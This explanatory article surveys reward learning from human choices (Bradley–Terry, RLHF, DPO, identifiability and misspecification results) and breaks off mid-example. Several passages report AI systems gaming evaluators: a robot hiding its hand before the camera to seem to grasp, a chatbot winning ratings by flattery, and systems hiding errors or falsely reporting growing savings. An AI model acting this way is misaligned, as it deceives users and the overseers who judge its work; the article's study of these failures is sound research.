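# Learning reward from the choices of uninformed or influenced people

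## What do reward-learning methods assume about the people who choose?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do. It expresses the result as a reward, which is a numerical score for each thing an AI system might produce. Engineers use it when they cannot write the scoring rule themselves. For example, nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind reply, but most people can read two replies and say which is better, even if they could not write the better one. Lambert gives this reason for collecting comparisons in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture for a course on the subject.

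The best-known reward-learning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies have used to train ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other chatbots. People compare outputs, an algorithm finds scores that would explain their choices, and further training makes the system more likely to produce outputs that score well. Some of these people are evaluators hired to judge outputs, while others are ordinary users who click on one of two answers.

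A reward-learning algorithm is given the answer a person picked and has to infer how much more that answer is worth than the alternative. To do this, it needs a rule that connects what people value to what they pick. Most methods use the same formula, which dates from 1952. It is simple, and powerful under the right conditions, but it makes assumptions about how people choose, and some of them are false of almost everyone some of the time.

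### From one choice to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes a typical comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of chatbots. Somebody asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One system answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was correct as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The training data contain the question, the two answers and which one the person preferred. They don't show whether the person knew that Zuma had left office or just liked the longer, more careful reply.

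A reward model is trained on many thousands of such records. Engineers take a language model already trained on large amounts of text and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it, the resulting model scores a response to a prompt in a single pass. The scores are meaningless at first. Training adjusts them by logistic regression on differences in score. The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person made. If both answers have the same score, that probability is a half and the loss is 0.69. The loss drops to 0.13 if the chosen answer is ahead by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it is behind by 2 points. Each adjustment is proportional to the probability of the opposite choice, so the scores change a lot after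 a surprising choice and very little after an expected one.

The last stage trains the chatbot itself. In reinforcement learning terms, the chatbot is a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (very often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Reward models become unreliable on text unlike anything the choosers judged, so engineers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training therefore aims to maximise the average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current and starting policies, where the divergence is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The choosers' judgements affect this stage only through the scores, so if the scores don't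 reflect what people want, the chatbot will be trained towards the wrong goal.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Write G(A) for the return of option A, meaning the total reward of everything that happens in it. For a chatbot's answer the return is just the answer's score. For a robot it is the sum over a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the chooser picks A over B as

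P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

where β, the sensitivity, sets how closely choices follow returns. At β = 0 the chooser is flipping a coin. As β grows, the better option wins more and more reliably. Papers on reward learning also call this Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random errors that become rarer as the gap in value widens.

Suppose β = 1 and A's return is 2 points higher than B's. The formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), so about 88% of choices go to A. The learner works backward from that 88% to the difference in return by taking the log-odds, ln(0.88 / 0.12), which is about 2.

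Suppose another person's sensitivity is only 0.5, but A is better for them by 4 points. The product is still 2, so they still choose A 88% of the time. We couldn't tell the two people apart from any number of comparisons, because sensitivity and difference appear in the formula only as a product. In practice, engineers set the sensitivity, β, to 1, and any difference from its true value changes the scale of the learned scores. This is harmless if β is the same for all the comparisons, since doubling every return doesn't change which policy is best. (With the drift penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving τ, which engineers tune anyway.) Adding the same constant to both returns doesn't change the choice probabilities either.

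Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 as a way to get rankings from paired comparisons, and in 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a related rule for choices among many options. Its use in modern AI began in 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and fitted a neural network to the choices with the logistic loss. The contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the resulting agents performed nearly as well on all eight robotics tasks as agents that had learned from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also added to the formula a 10% chance that the chooser answers at random, because they assumed that people make mistakes at some constant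 rate however obvious the right answer is.

### Direct preference optimisation

Since 2023 many engineers have skipped the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that, for any reward r, the policy that best trades reward against the drift penalty gives each answer its starting probability times e^(r/τ), divided by a constant Z that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives τ times the logarithm of (new probability / starting probability), plus a term in Z. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z cancels. The resulting loss contains only the chatbot's own probabilities, so one round of training on the comparisons replaces two stages. DPO still fits the same logistic curve to the same choices,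 with the log-ratio in place of the reward, so any way in which the curve misdescribes people carries over. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO, like the earlier method, doesn't specify whose preferences count when choosers disagree.

### How much current training relies on the formula

Reward-learning methods assume quite a lot about the people who choose, judging by research published in 2026. Liu and colleagues call training a reward model and then a policy the standard framework. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calls Bradley–Terry the predominant approach to learning from comparisons. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry and its extension to rankings of several answers as pervasive in the later training of language models. Lambert says that almost everyone trains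 on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", even though some evaluators fill in a graded scale. One early Anthropic interface offered eight steps between "A is much better" and "B is much better". Reducing those ratings to pairs keeps which answer the evaluator preferred but discards how strongly they preferred it.

Not all methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sorts seven popular methods by their choice model and puts four of them, including PPO-based RLHF and DPO, under Bradley–Terry. Of the remaining three, identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single good-or-bad labels and models people using prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. A larger change may be under way in reward models themselves.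 *CDRRM* (2026) calls Bradley–Terry scoring traditional and reports a shift towards reward models that write out their reasoning, often with a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula, a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria.

Rubrics may shift the problem but do not remove it, because somebody still has to decide which criteria matter and by how much. Some of the automated methods that *CDRRM* reviews also extract their rubrics from preference data, so they still depend on people's comparisons. Surveys cover only published work. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the process, so nobody outside the large companies can say exactly what those companies do with the clicks they collect.

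### Beyond pairs: reward-rational choice

Besides picking one of two answers, people reveal what they want by demonstrating a task, pushing a robot's arm aside, or hitting the off switch. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one formalism covers all of these. It starts with the set of options the person was choosing from, even if nobody laid those options out. A grounding function then translates each option into something the robot could do, so that the option has a return. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to β times that return. With two options that translate into themselves, this is the Bradley–Terry model again.

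The translation is useful for feedback such as pressing an off switch, which has no return of its own. The person can press the switch or let the robot carry on. Pressing it translates into a trajectory in which the robot does what it has done so far and then stands still, so the press counts as preferring standing still to whatever the robot was about to do. Similarly, a demonstration counts as a choice from all the trajectories the person could have shown.

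Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. If we know only that someone's choices come within some margin of the best available, on average, Boltzmann rationality is the distribution that adds the least further information. This is a decent argument for using the formula when we know nothing else about the chooser, but it isn't evidence that people behave that way. Jeon and colleagues also point out that the learner can get the options wrong when they are implicit. If someone demonstrates a jerky movement because her wrist is stiff, a learner that wrongly assumes she was choosing among all possible movements will infer that she likes jerky ones. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the framework as the general model of human feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons and off switches.

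### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Suppose a chooser fits the formula exactly and sees everything. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much a learner could discover about this person's values from unlimited comparisons, and it is about as much as one could hope for.

With unlimited data, the learner has the exact probability with which the chooser picks any trajectory over any other. The logistic curve always rises, so each probability corresponds to one difference in return and no other. Fix one trajectory as the zero point, and the differences from it give the return of all the rest. The comparisons therefore determine the return function up to a single constant added to every trajectory. Such a constant cannot change which policy does best on average, so the comparisons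 determine the optimal policy as well. (If β is unknown, they leave a common positive scale open too, which makes no difference to the optimal policy either.)

Comparisons only partly determine the reward for each step, because many ways of dividing reward among the steps give the same totals. They also give no information about events that cannot happen in the training environment, which matters if someone uses the learned reward where those events can happen.

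Oddly, a chooser who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does. Suppose three outcomes have returns of 10, 9 and 0 in one case, and 10, 1 and 0 in another. An error-free chooser always picks the first outcome over the second and the second over the third, so her choices reveal only the order of the outcomes, which is the same in both cases. But a robot that has to decide between the middle outcome for certain and a coin-flip between the best and the worst should take the sure thing in the first case (9 against an average of 5) and the gamble in the second (1 against 5). The mistakes of a chooser with β = 1 distinguish the two cases, because she picks the middle outcome over the best one 27% of the time in the first and almost never in the second.

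So the learner can infer how strongly people prefer an option, not just which one they prefer, only from the pattern of their errors. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends very heavily on the exact form of those errors. For example, Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% of answers being random. Someone who answers at random that often will choose the better option at most 95% of the time, however much better it is. The plain formula turns 95% into a difference of about 2.9 points, so it can give the same score to a trivial improvement and to the difference between a working bridge and a collapsed one.

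### What the formula takes for granted

The 2017 experiments also produced a failure unrelated to the shape of the curve. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of the work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects while evaluators watched through one camera. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This looked the same on screen as a real grasp, so evaluators had no reason to prefer the real one, and showing the same footage to more evaluators would not have helped. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, and did not change the choice model.

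The guarantee can fail for several reasons, one of which is that the people choosing see too little. The learned reward is correct only if all of the following are true.

1. The chooser has a stable reward that fits on one scale. An office worker who wants blunt criticism of her draft on Monday, and after a bad week wants encouragement, does not have one.
2. The chooser sees everything relevant. A user who gives a thumbs-up to the summary of a web page she never opened is judging the prose.
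3. The chooser's beliefs about consequences are correct. A tenant picks the fiercer of two draft letters because he is sure that the landlord will give in, and the landlord calls a lawyer.
4. The chooser takes equal care over every comparison. By the two-hundredth pair of the afternoon, an evaluator is skimming.
5. The chooser's errors are only random. People in a hurry tend to take the longer answer for the better one, and they err in the same direction each time, so asking more of them does not average it away.
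6. The system influences neither the choice nor the preference behind it. A chatbot that praises a user's business plan may get a better rating for the praise, and after some months of it the user may have come to want praise more than advice.

Researchers know these assumptions can fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating Bradley–Terry as a local approximation and lists fatigue, ambiguous cases, task instructions and differences in expertise among the factors the model omits. It is harder to determine how much damage each failure does.

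Suppose that evaluators judge answers about code attentively, with β = 1, and answers about medicine wearily, with β = 0.5. When the true difference between two answers is 2 points, they prefer the better one 88% of the time for code and 73% for medicine. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers a difference of only 1 from the 73%. It ranks the answers correctly in both fields but gives medical quality half as much weight, only because people were tired. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to let β vary with the expertise of the evaluator or the kind of feedback. It criticizes them for setting β for a whole scenario, when people's reliability differs from one pair of answers to the next.

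The strongest recent challenge to the assumptions of stable rewards and random errors is *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). It cites decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and will form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues then searched two datasets of human feedback for people who rated equivalent items inconsistently. Excluding the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors should mostly cancel out in an average, but these did not. The remaining majority was not necessarily right, because inconsistent raters may also differ from the others in what they value. Ghafouri and colleagues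 also accept that people probably have real preferences when one answer is plainly better. The problem is worst on contested questions of value, where a company would most want to know what people think.

Theorists have studied the sixth assumption less. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a system can hide its error messages from the chooser, and they acknowledge that they set influence aside. In their model, the chooser has one fixed reward and no changing inner state, and observations depend on the state of the world, not directly on what the system does. As an example of what this leaves out, they describe an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures the owner that the savings are growing while they shrink.

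None of these failures stops the training, which still returns a full set of scores when choices do not fit the formula (when they run in a circle, for example). Pukdee and colleagues prove that these are the scores whose predicted choices come closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. So if the formula is wrong, the learned reward depends on which pairs somebody happened to collect, and two companies with identical choosers could end up with different rewards. The usual checks may not catch the problem. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators in its experiments did not notice that their preferences had been swapped, and that reward models trained on the unstable labels showed no visible change in the standard metrics.

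Instead of using the fixed formula, a learner could estimate people's actual pattern of error along with their values. It would still need further assumptions about the people choosing, because their choices alone are not enough to determine both.

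## Can a person's values be separated from their mistakes?

Someone who smokes every day may value smoking more than her health, or she may value her health more and keep giving in. A learner that observes only her smoking has to infer how much of her behaviour comes from her values and how much from error. Most research on this problem belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from people's actions instead of from comparisons. Much of this research, but not all, also applies to comparisons.

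### Every reward fits every behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward and a planner. The reward represents what she wants. The planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy, meaning an action for each situation, and it contains all her skill, bias and confusion. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. To make inferring the reward as easy as they can, they assume the learner already knows how the world works and what she would do in every situation.

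Even so, it can't rule out any reward, because any reward can be paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives, and that pair is compatible with π. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, although it resolves some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning.

Three compatible pairs are especially simple. In the first, the smoker is perfectly rational. Her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so she wanted each cigarette when she lit it. In the second, she is perfectly anti-rational. Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always picks the worst action. In the third, she is indifferent. Her reward is always zero, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. An assistant acting on the rational pair would fetch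 her cigarettes. Acting on the anti-rational pair, it would try to stop her doing anything she does, and acting on the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do anything in particular.

The possible damage is large. Regret is the gap between the return an assistant gets for a person and the best return it could have got. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward is at least half the maximum possible. The assistant can't rule out that reward, because every reward is compatible with the person's behaviour.

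### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the true pair

Scientists often face this sort of problem and usually deal with it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference favors a planner that ignores its input, even though such a planner seems contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

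Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for π. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. But a program for π needs only a few extra lines to produce any of the three pairs above. For the rational pair, those lines are "give a reward of 1 if the action is the one π would take, otherwise 0" and "choose the action with the highest reward". All three pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

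The true pair is probably more complicated, because it contains information that π lacks. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains only the prices people end up paying, while the true pair would also have to specify how much of each price came from anchoring on those digits and how much from liking the product. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove that this makes the true pair more complex, and they call the claim a conjecture. They support it with the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule, and with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. In one study, for example, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically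 different ways.

One could doubt the conjecture, since a compact theory of the brain may some day account for both our desires and our biases. But part of the result would still hold. Given any pair of planner and reward function, we can reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses it back before planning, and the behaviour stays the same. This adds little more than two minus signs to the description. So however simple the true pair is, there is another almost as simple with exactly the opposite values.

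Armstrong and Mindermann also consider possible fixes. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above but allow mixtures of them, such as one pair for half of all situations and another for the rest. The argument needs a reasonable programming language, since someone could rig a language to give the true pair a one-character name, but they would have to know the true pair already to do so.

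Comparisons have the same ambiguity. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a choice depends only on β(G(A) − G(B)), which stays the same if β and all the returns change sign. Someone who likes good answers and usually picks them therefore produces the same data as someone who likes bad answers but usually picks good ones by mistake. Engineers never notice this because they set β to 1, which already assumes that people tend to choose what they consider better.

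### What has to come from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumption" for a belief about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as acting sensibly, that no observation of behaviour can establish. They compare the need for such assumptions to Hume's claim that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". They don't conclude that learning values is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation.

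Psychological evidence might help separate a person's values from their mistakes. In an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that loses only if he has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. If she wants money, she calls because the odds make four tens very unlikely. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she calls because his confidence suggests that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation but lead to the same call. Someone who could see how Alice estimated her chances could tell which she wanted, but they would first have to know which process in her head was the estimate. In real life we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that works only if we assume that she then acts on what she wants.

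The theorem shows that values can't be inferred from behaviour and simplicity alone. Almost nobody tries to infer them that way, but the theorem also limits what data can do for the methods people do use. However well a learner predicts someone's choices, its accuracy can't show that it has correctly separated the person's values from their errors.

### Inferring tastes, beliefs and temptations together

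A year before that theorem, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed what a learner can infer with assumptions from psychology. Their program considers a large set of possible people. Each has some utility for every outcome, some beliefs about the world, some random noise in her choices, and possibly a weakness for whatever is close at hand. The program uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the people who would likely have acted as the observed person did. The output is a joint probability distribution over these traits, so it can represent that someone either likes noodles and is misinformed or dislikes noodles and is well informed.

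Hyperbolic discounting is a weakness that reduces the value of an outcome d steps away to 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days ($3.44) is worth more than $100 in 30 days ($3.23). People who discount this way make plans and then abandon them when the time comes. A "naive" discounter doesn't expect this to happen, while a "sophisticated" one does and takes precautions.

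Evans and colleagues tested the program on walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. In one walk, Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but stops on the way at the farther donut shop and eats there. This route is strange whatever she likes, because a café lover would have kept walking and a donut lover would have gone to the branch nearer to where she started.

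Suppose the nearer donut shop is 2 steps from the start, the farther one 3 and the café 6, that k = 1, and that a donut is worth 10 to Alice. If she is a naive discounter, we can use her choices to bound the café's value to her, V. At the start she preferred the café to the nearer donut shop, so V/7 is more than 10/3, which means V is more than about 23. At the door of the farther donut shop, with the café still 3 steps away, she gave in, so V/4 is less than 10, which means V is less than 40. She therefore values the café more than twice as much as the donut she ate.

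Now suppose that Alice doesn't discount but didn't know that the nearer branch was open. Then she was heading for donuts and likes them better than the café. Or she knew it was open and prefers the donuts at the farther branch. Whether her walk shows that she prefers the café or donuts depends on which mistake, if any, she made.

People reasoned much as the program did. When 31 people explained Alice's walk without any background information, their three most common types of explanation were also the program's top three, and both ranked ignorance and plain preference above temptation. Temptation is less probable because it explains the walk only for a narrow range of values, like the one between 23 and 40. In a separate experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and saw that she had gone to the café on two earlier days. They rated temptation the best explanation of her stopping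 for donuts.

In the last experiment, 50 people watched someone eat donuts twice and go to the café once, by a detour that avoided the donut shop. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A version of the program that didn't account for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts. The margin of error was 7 points, so the 54% is compatible with an even split. The result is therefore better evidence that people don't just count choices than that they detected a preference for the café. The program's 59% also depends on how much random noise it assumed in advance, and would be higher if it assumed less.

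The human judges had no access to the walker's real preferences either, because she was a drawing on a grid. Their agreement with the program shows that it makes roughly the same assumptions as people do. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. Sharing them with people may be exactly what a learner needs, but people can share a mistaken theory of one another. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement.

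In principle, the method would work for comparisons, but a choice between two chatbot answers contains much less information than a walk. The detour around the donut shop suggests temptation, and the comparison has no equivalent. The result would therefore depend more on the learner's initial assumptions.

### Learning the errors from data

Nobody can list every human bias in advance, and assuming the wrong one can be worse than assuming none. Suppose a student underestimates how long a paper will take. She starts a month early, expecting to need two weeks, but works through several nights and misses the deadline. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and an assistant acting on this might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than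 Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy.

They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the mirror image also plans in the same way across tasks. So they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the learner is given the person's rewards in some of the tasks, uses them to model her errors, and then infers her rewards in the rest. The other version assumes that she is close to optimal, so the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts to her behaviour.

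The tests used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids. One planned optimally. The others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, prone to temptation or noisy, and some combined these traits. The learner inferred a reward from 8,000 demonstrations, and Shah and colleagues measured how much true reward an optimal planner would get by pursuing the inferred one. They also tested how well each learner predicted the demonstrator's actions on new grids.

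| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward, average over all demonstrators | Actions predicted correctly, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from optimal planning | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

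The bottom row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. The learner with no starting assumption predicted the demonstrator's behaviour most accurately but got almost none of the reward. A company that chose among the learners by their accuracy on held-out behaviour would have picked this one.

Learning the demonstrators' biases raised the reward modestly, and approximation error in the network lowered it by more. When the demonstrator was optimal, the learner got 98% of the reward with an exact planner in place of the network, against 86 to 89% with the learned planners. The exact planner also did better than both learning methods on all five demonstrators that were biased but not noisy, although it wasn't built for their biases. But it dropped to about 9% on the demonstrator whose only flaw was random noise. Shah and colleagues expected better neural planners to reduce the approximation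 error, and a network built today might well do so. The result in the bottom row comes from the missing assumption, so a better network wouldn't fix it.

For comparisons, questions whose right answers the company already knows could serve as the counterpart to tasks with known rewards. Evaluators' errors on those questions would show how they tend to go wrong, but the learner would have to assume that they go wrong in the same way on questions nobody can check. Shah and colleagues call their own version of this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

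### When a known error helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a person's bias can reveal their values if the learner knows what the bias is. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, an illusion of control and several forms of short-sightedness, and gave the learner a correct model of each. In a set of small random problems, every kind except one (based on prospect theory) had some strength at which it revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did.

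One of their examples is a frozen lake with holes in the ice, a large prize worth 4 and a small prize worth either 1 or nothing. A rational walker goes around the holes to the large prize in either case, so her path reveals nothing about the small one. A short-sighted walker goes for the small prize only if it is worth something, so her path shows whether it is worth 1 or nothing.

The effect also appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Chan and colleagues measured the learner's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, which is 1.386 for a learner that gives all four equal probability. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, and the learner's error was 1.383. When the driver planned only three steps ahead and was impatient enough, he went off the road to overtake the car in front.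 The error fell to 0.690, about what it would be if the learner had ruled out two of the four rewards.

Chan and colleagues prove that, with one situation and two actions, a Boltzmann-rational person's choices can reveal everything about the reward in cases where a perfectly rational person's choices reveal nothing. Occasional mistakes help a learner fitting the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons in the same way.

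When the learner had the wrong model of the person, the results were much worse. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small prize nearby because she never considered a large one farther off. A learner that treats her as Boltzmann-rational infers that the small prize must be nearly as good as the large one. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the learner's initial guesses. Approximate knowledge of the bias often helped, though. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength frequently did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did one that modelled short-sightedness in slightly the wrong way.

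Chan and colleagues think that learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them rational. But they simulated all their subjects, so they could give the learner the correct bias. They explain that nobody knows a real subject's true reward, so nobody can check which bias the subject has.

### The cost of a wrong model

Any model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so it would be useful to know which errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives an exact condition for a learner with unlimited data. Two rewards are equivalent here if they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose that, if the model were correct, the learner would infer a reward equivalent to the person's own. Then an error in the model is harmless if and only if she behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to hers.

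The framework covers any data that depend on a reward, including comparisons. Setting β to 1 meets the condition even if the true value is different, because an error in β that is the same for every comparison changes only the scale of the returns. The condition fails for an evaluator who unthinkingly gives longer answers an extra point. He chooses exactly as a standard chooser who values length would, so the learner fits his choices perfectly but infers a reward that isn't equivalent to his own.

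This condition counts a slightly inaccurate reward as wrong, just like one that is completely backwards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced it with a distance between rewards, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and can be as large as 1. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the reward.

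They also criticise an earlier analysis by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, which compared rewards by ordinary straight-line distance. Two rewards can be arbitrarily close by that measure and still rank every policy in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a single reward fits the data best, which is seldom true, and many of their results need strong log-concavity, a mathematical condition that may not hold in ordinary cases.

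Skalse and Abate's 2024 result is about policies, so it concerns observed actions, but learning from comparisons can be just as fragile. Suppose answer A is really 2 points better than answer B, but the evaluators are exhausted and their sensitivity (β) is only 0.01. They pick A 50.5% of the time. A bias that lowers this by one percentage point, to 49.5%, makes the learner rank B above A. If these are the only two options, the learned reward is the exact reverse of the true one, at a distance of 1. The same bias would hardly matter with attentive evaluators (β = 1), who pick A 88% of the time. Small biases therefore do the most damage where choices are nearly random, and people's choices can be nearly random even when a lot is at stake.

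The learner can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. Suppose a man in a village without charging points buys a diesel car. If the learner thinks an electric car was a real option for him, it will infer that he dislikes electric cars. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) showed that such errors are sometimes catastrophic. Comparisons are safer because both answers are on the screen, but the same error can still occur. If a company's guidelines forbid evaluators to pick any answer that gives a drug dosage, a learner unaware of the rule will infer that people don't want to know dosages.

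### People who are still learning

All these models treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. But someone new to films may try comedies, westerns and horror before finding out that she likes thrillers, so her early choices are weak evidence of her taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees such a person's choices but not how much she enjoyed them.

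An observer can find a person's favourite option under a weak assumption called no regret, which is that the average amount she loses by not always picking the best option shrinks to zero over time. The observer only has to guess that her most recent choice is the best option. If rewards are between 0 and 1, his total loss from acting on these guesses exceeds hers by at most 1.

Knowing that a person has no regret about her choices tells an observer only that she prefers no available option to the ones she chose. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 to her and everything else is worth 0, or if she likes all films equally. No method can tell these cases apart, so in at least one of them the observer's estimate of her reward stays wrong by a fixed amount however long he watches. The error is harmless while thrillers are available, but it matters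 if they run out, because a comedy would be worth nothing to her in the first case and as much as a thriller in the second.

A stronger assumption restores a guarantee. Suppose she always chooses in a Boltzmann-rational way according to her current estimates of how much she likes each option, and these estimates approach the truth fast enough. She then still sometimes picks options she likes less, and the observer can infer how much less she likes them from how often she picks them. He counts how often she has chosen each option, takes logarithms and divides by β. If her total error after T choices grows like √T, his grows only slightly faster, so his average error per choice goes to zero.

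For example, suppose β = 1, thrillers are worth 2 points more to her than comedies, and she picks between them at random for the first 100 nights, before she knows which she prefers. The observer's estimate of the difference is about 1.7 after 1,000 nights and about 1.96 after 10,000, because the random choices stay in the record but make up a smaller and smaller share of it.

The guarantee requires the observer to know β. Otherwise, he learns the differences only up to a common scale. The bound applies only after she has tried every option at least once, and it is very loose for options she rarely picks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that Boltzmann rationality is a poor model of limited human reasoning, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option.

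The simplest version of the model, in which a person repeatedly chooses from the same list, roughly fits a chatbot user who regularly picks between two styles of answer and finds out how well each works for her. It fits a hired evaluator poorly, because he compares a new pair each time and seldom learns whether the answer he preferred was any good. Nothing in his work would therefore bring his estimates closer to the truth.

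## How do beliefs about what happens next affect a comparison?

Most comparisons show people only part of a longer sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues' contractors judged very short clips, and an evaluator who picks the better of two chatbot replies doesn't see what the user then does with it. People guess what happens next, as anyone shown two chess games that stop at move 20 will think about who is going to win. Their choice depends on their expectations as well as their values, and the expectations may be wrong.

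The usual way of applying the Bradley–Terry formula to fragments assumes that the chooser adds up the reward inside each fragment and ignores what they expect to happen afterward. Researchers have proposed three alternatives that keep the logistic curve but replace this sum with a different score.

### Four scores for the same clips

Suppose an evaluator watches two three-minute clips of a self-driving car on its way home. The car loses 1 point for each minute of driving and 40 points for going over a cliff. In the cliff clip, the car starts 10 minutes from home by the fastest route, which runs along a cliff. It follows that route and ends 7 minutes from home. In the town clip, the car starts 6 minutes from home, takes a wrong turn, and ends 5 minutes from home.

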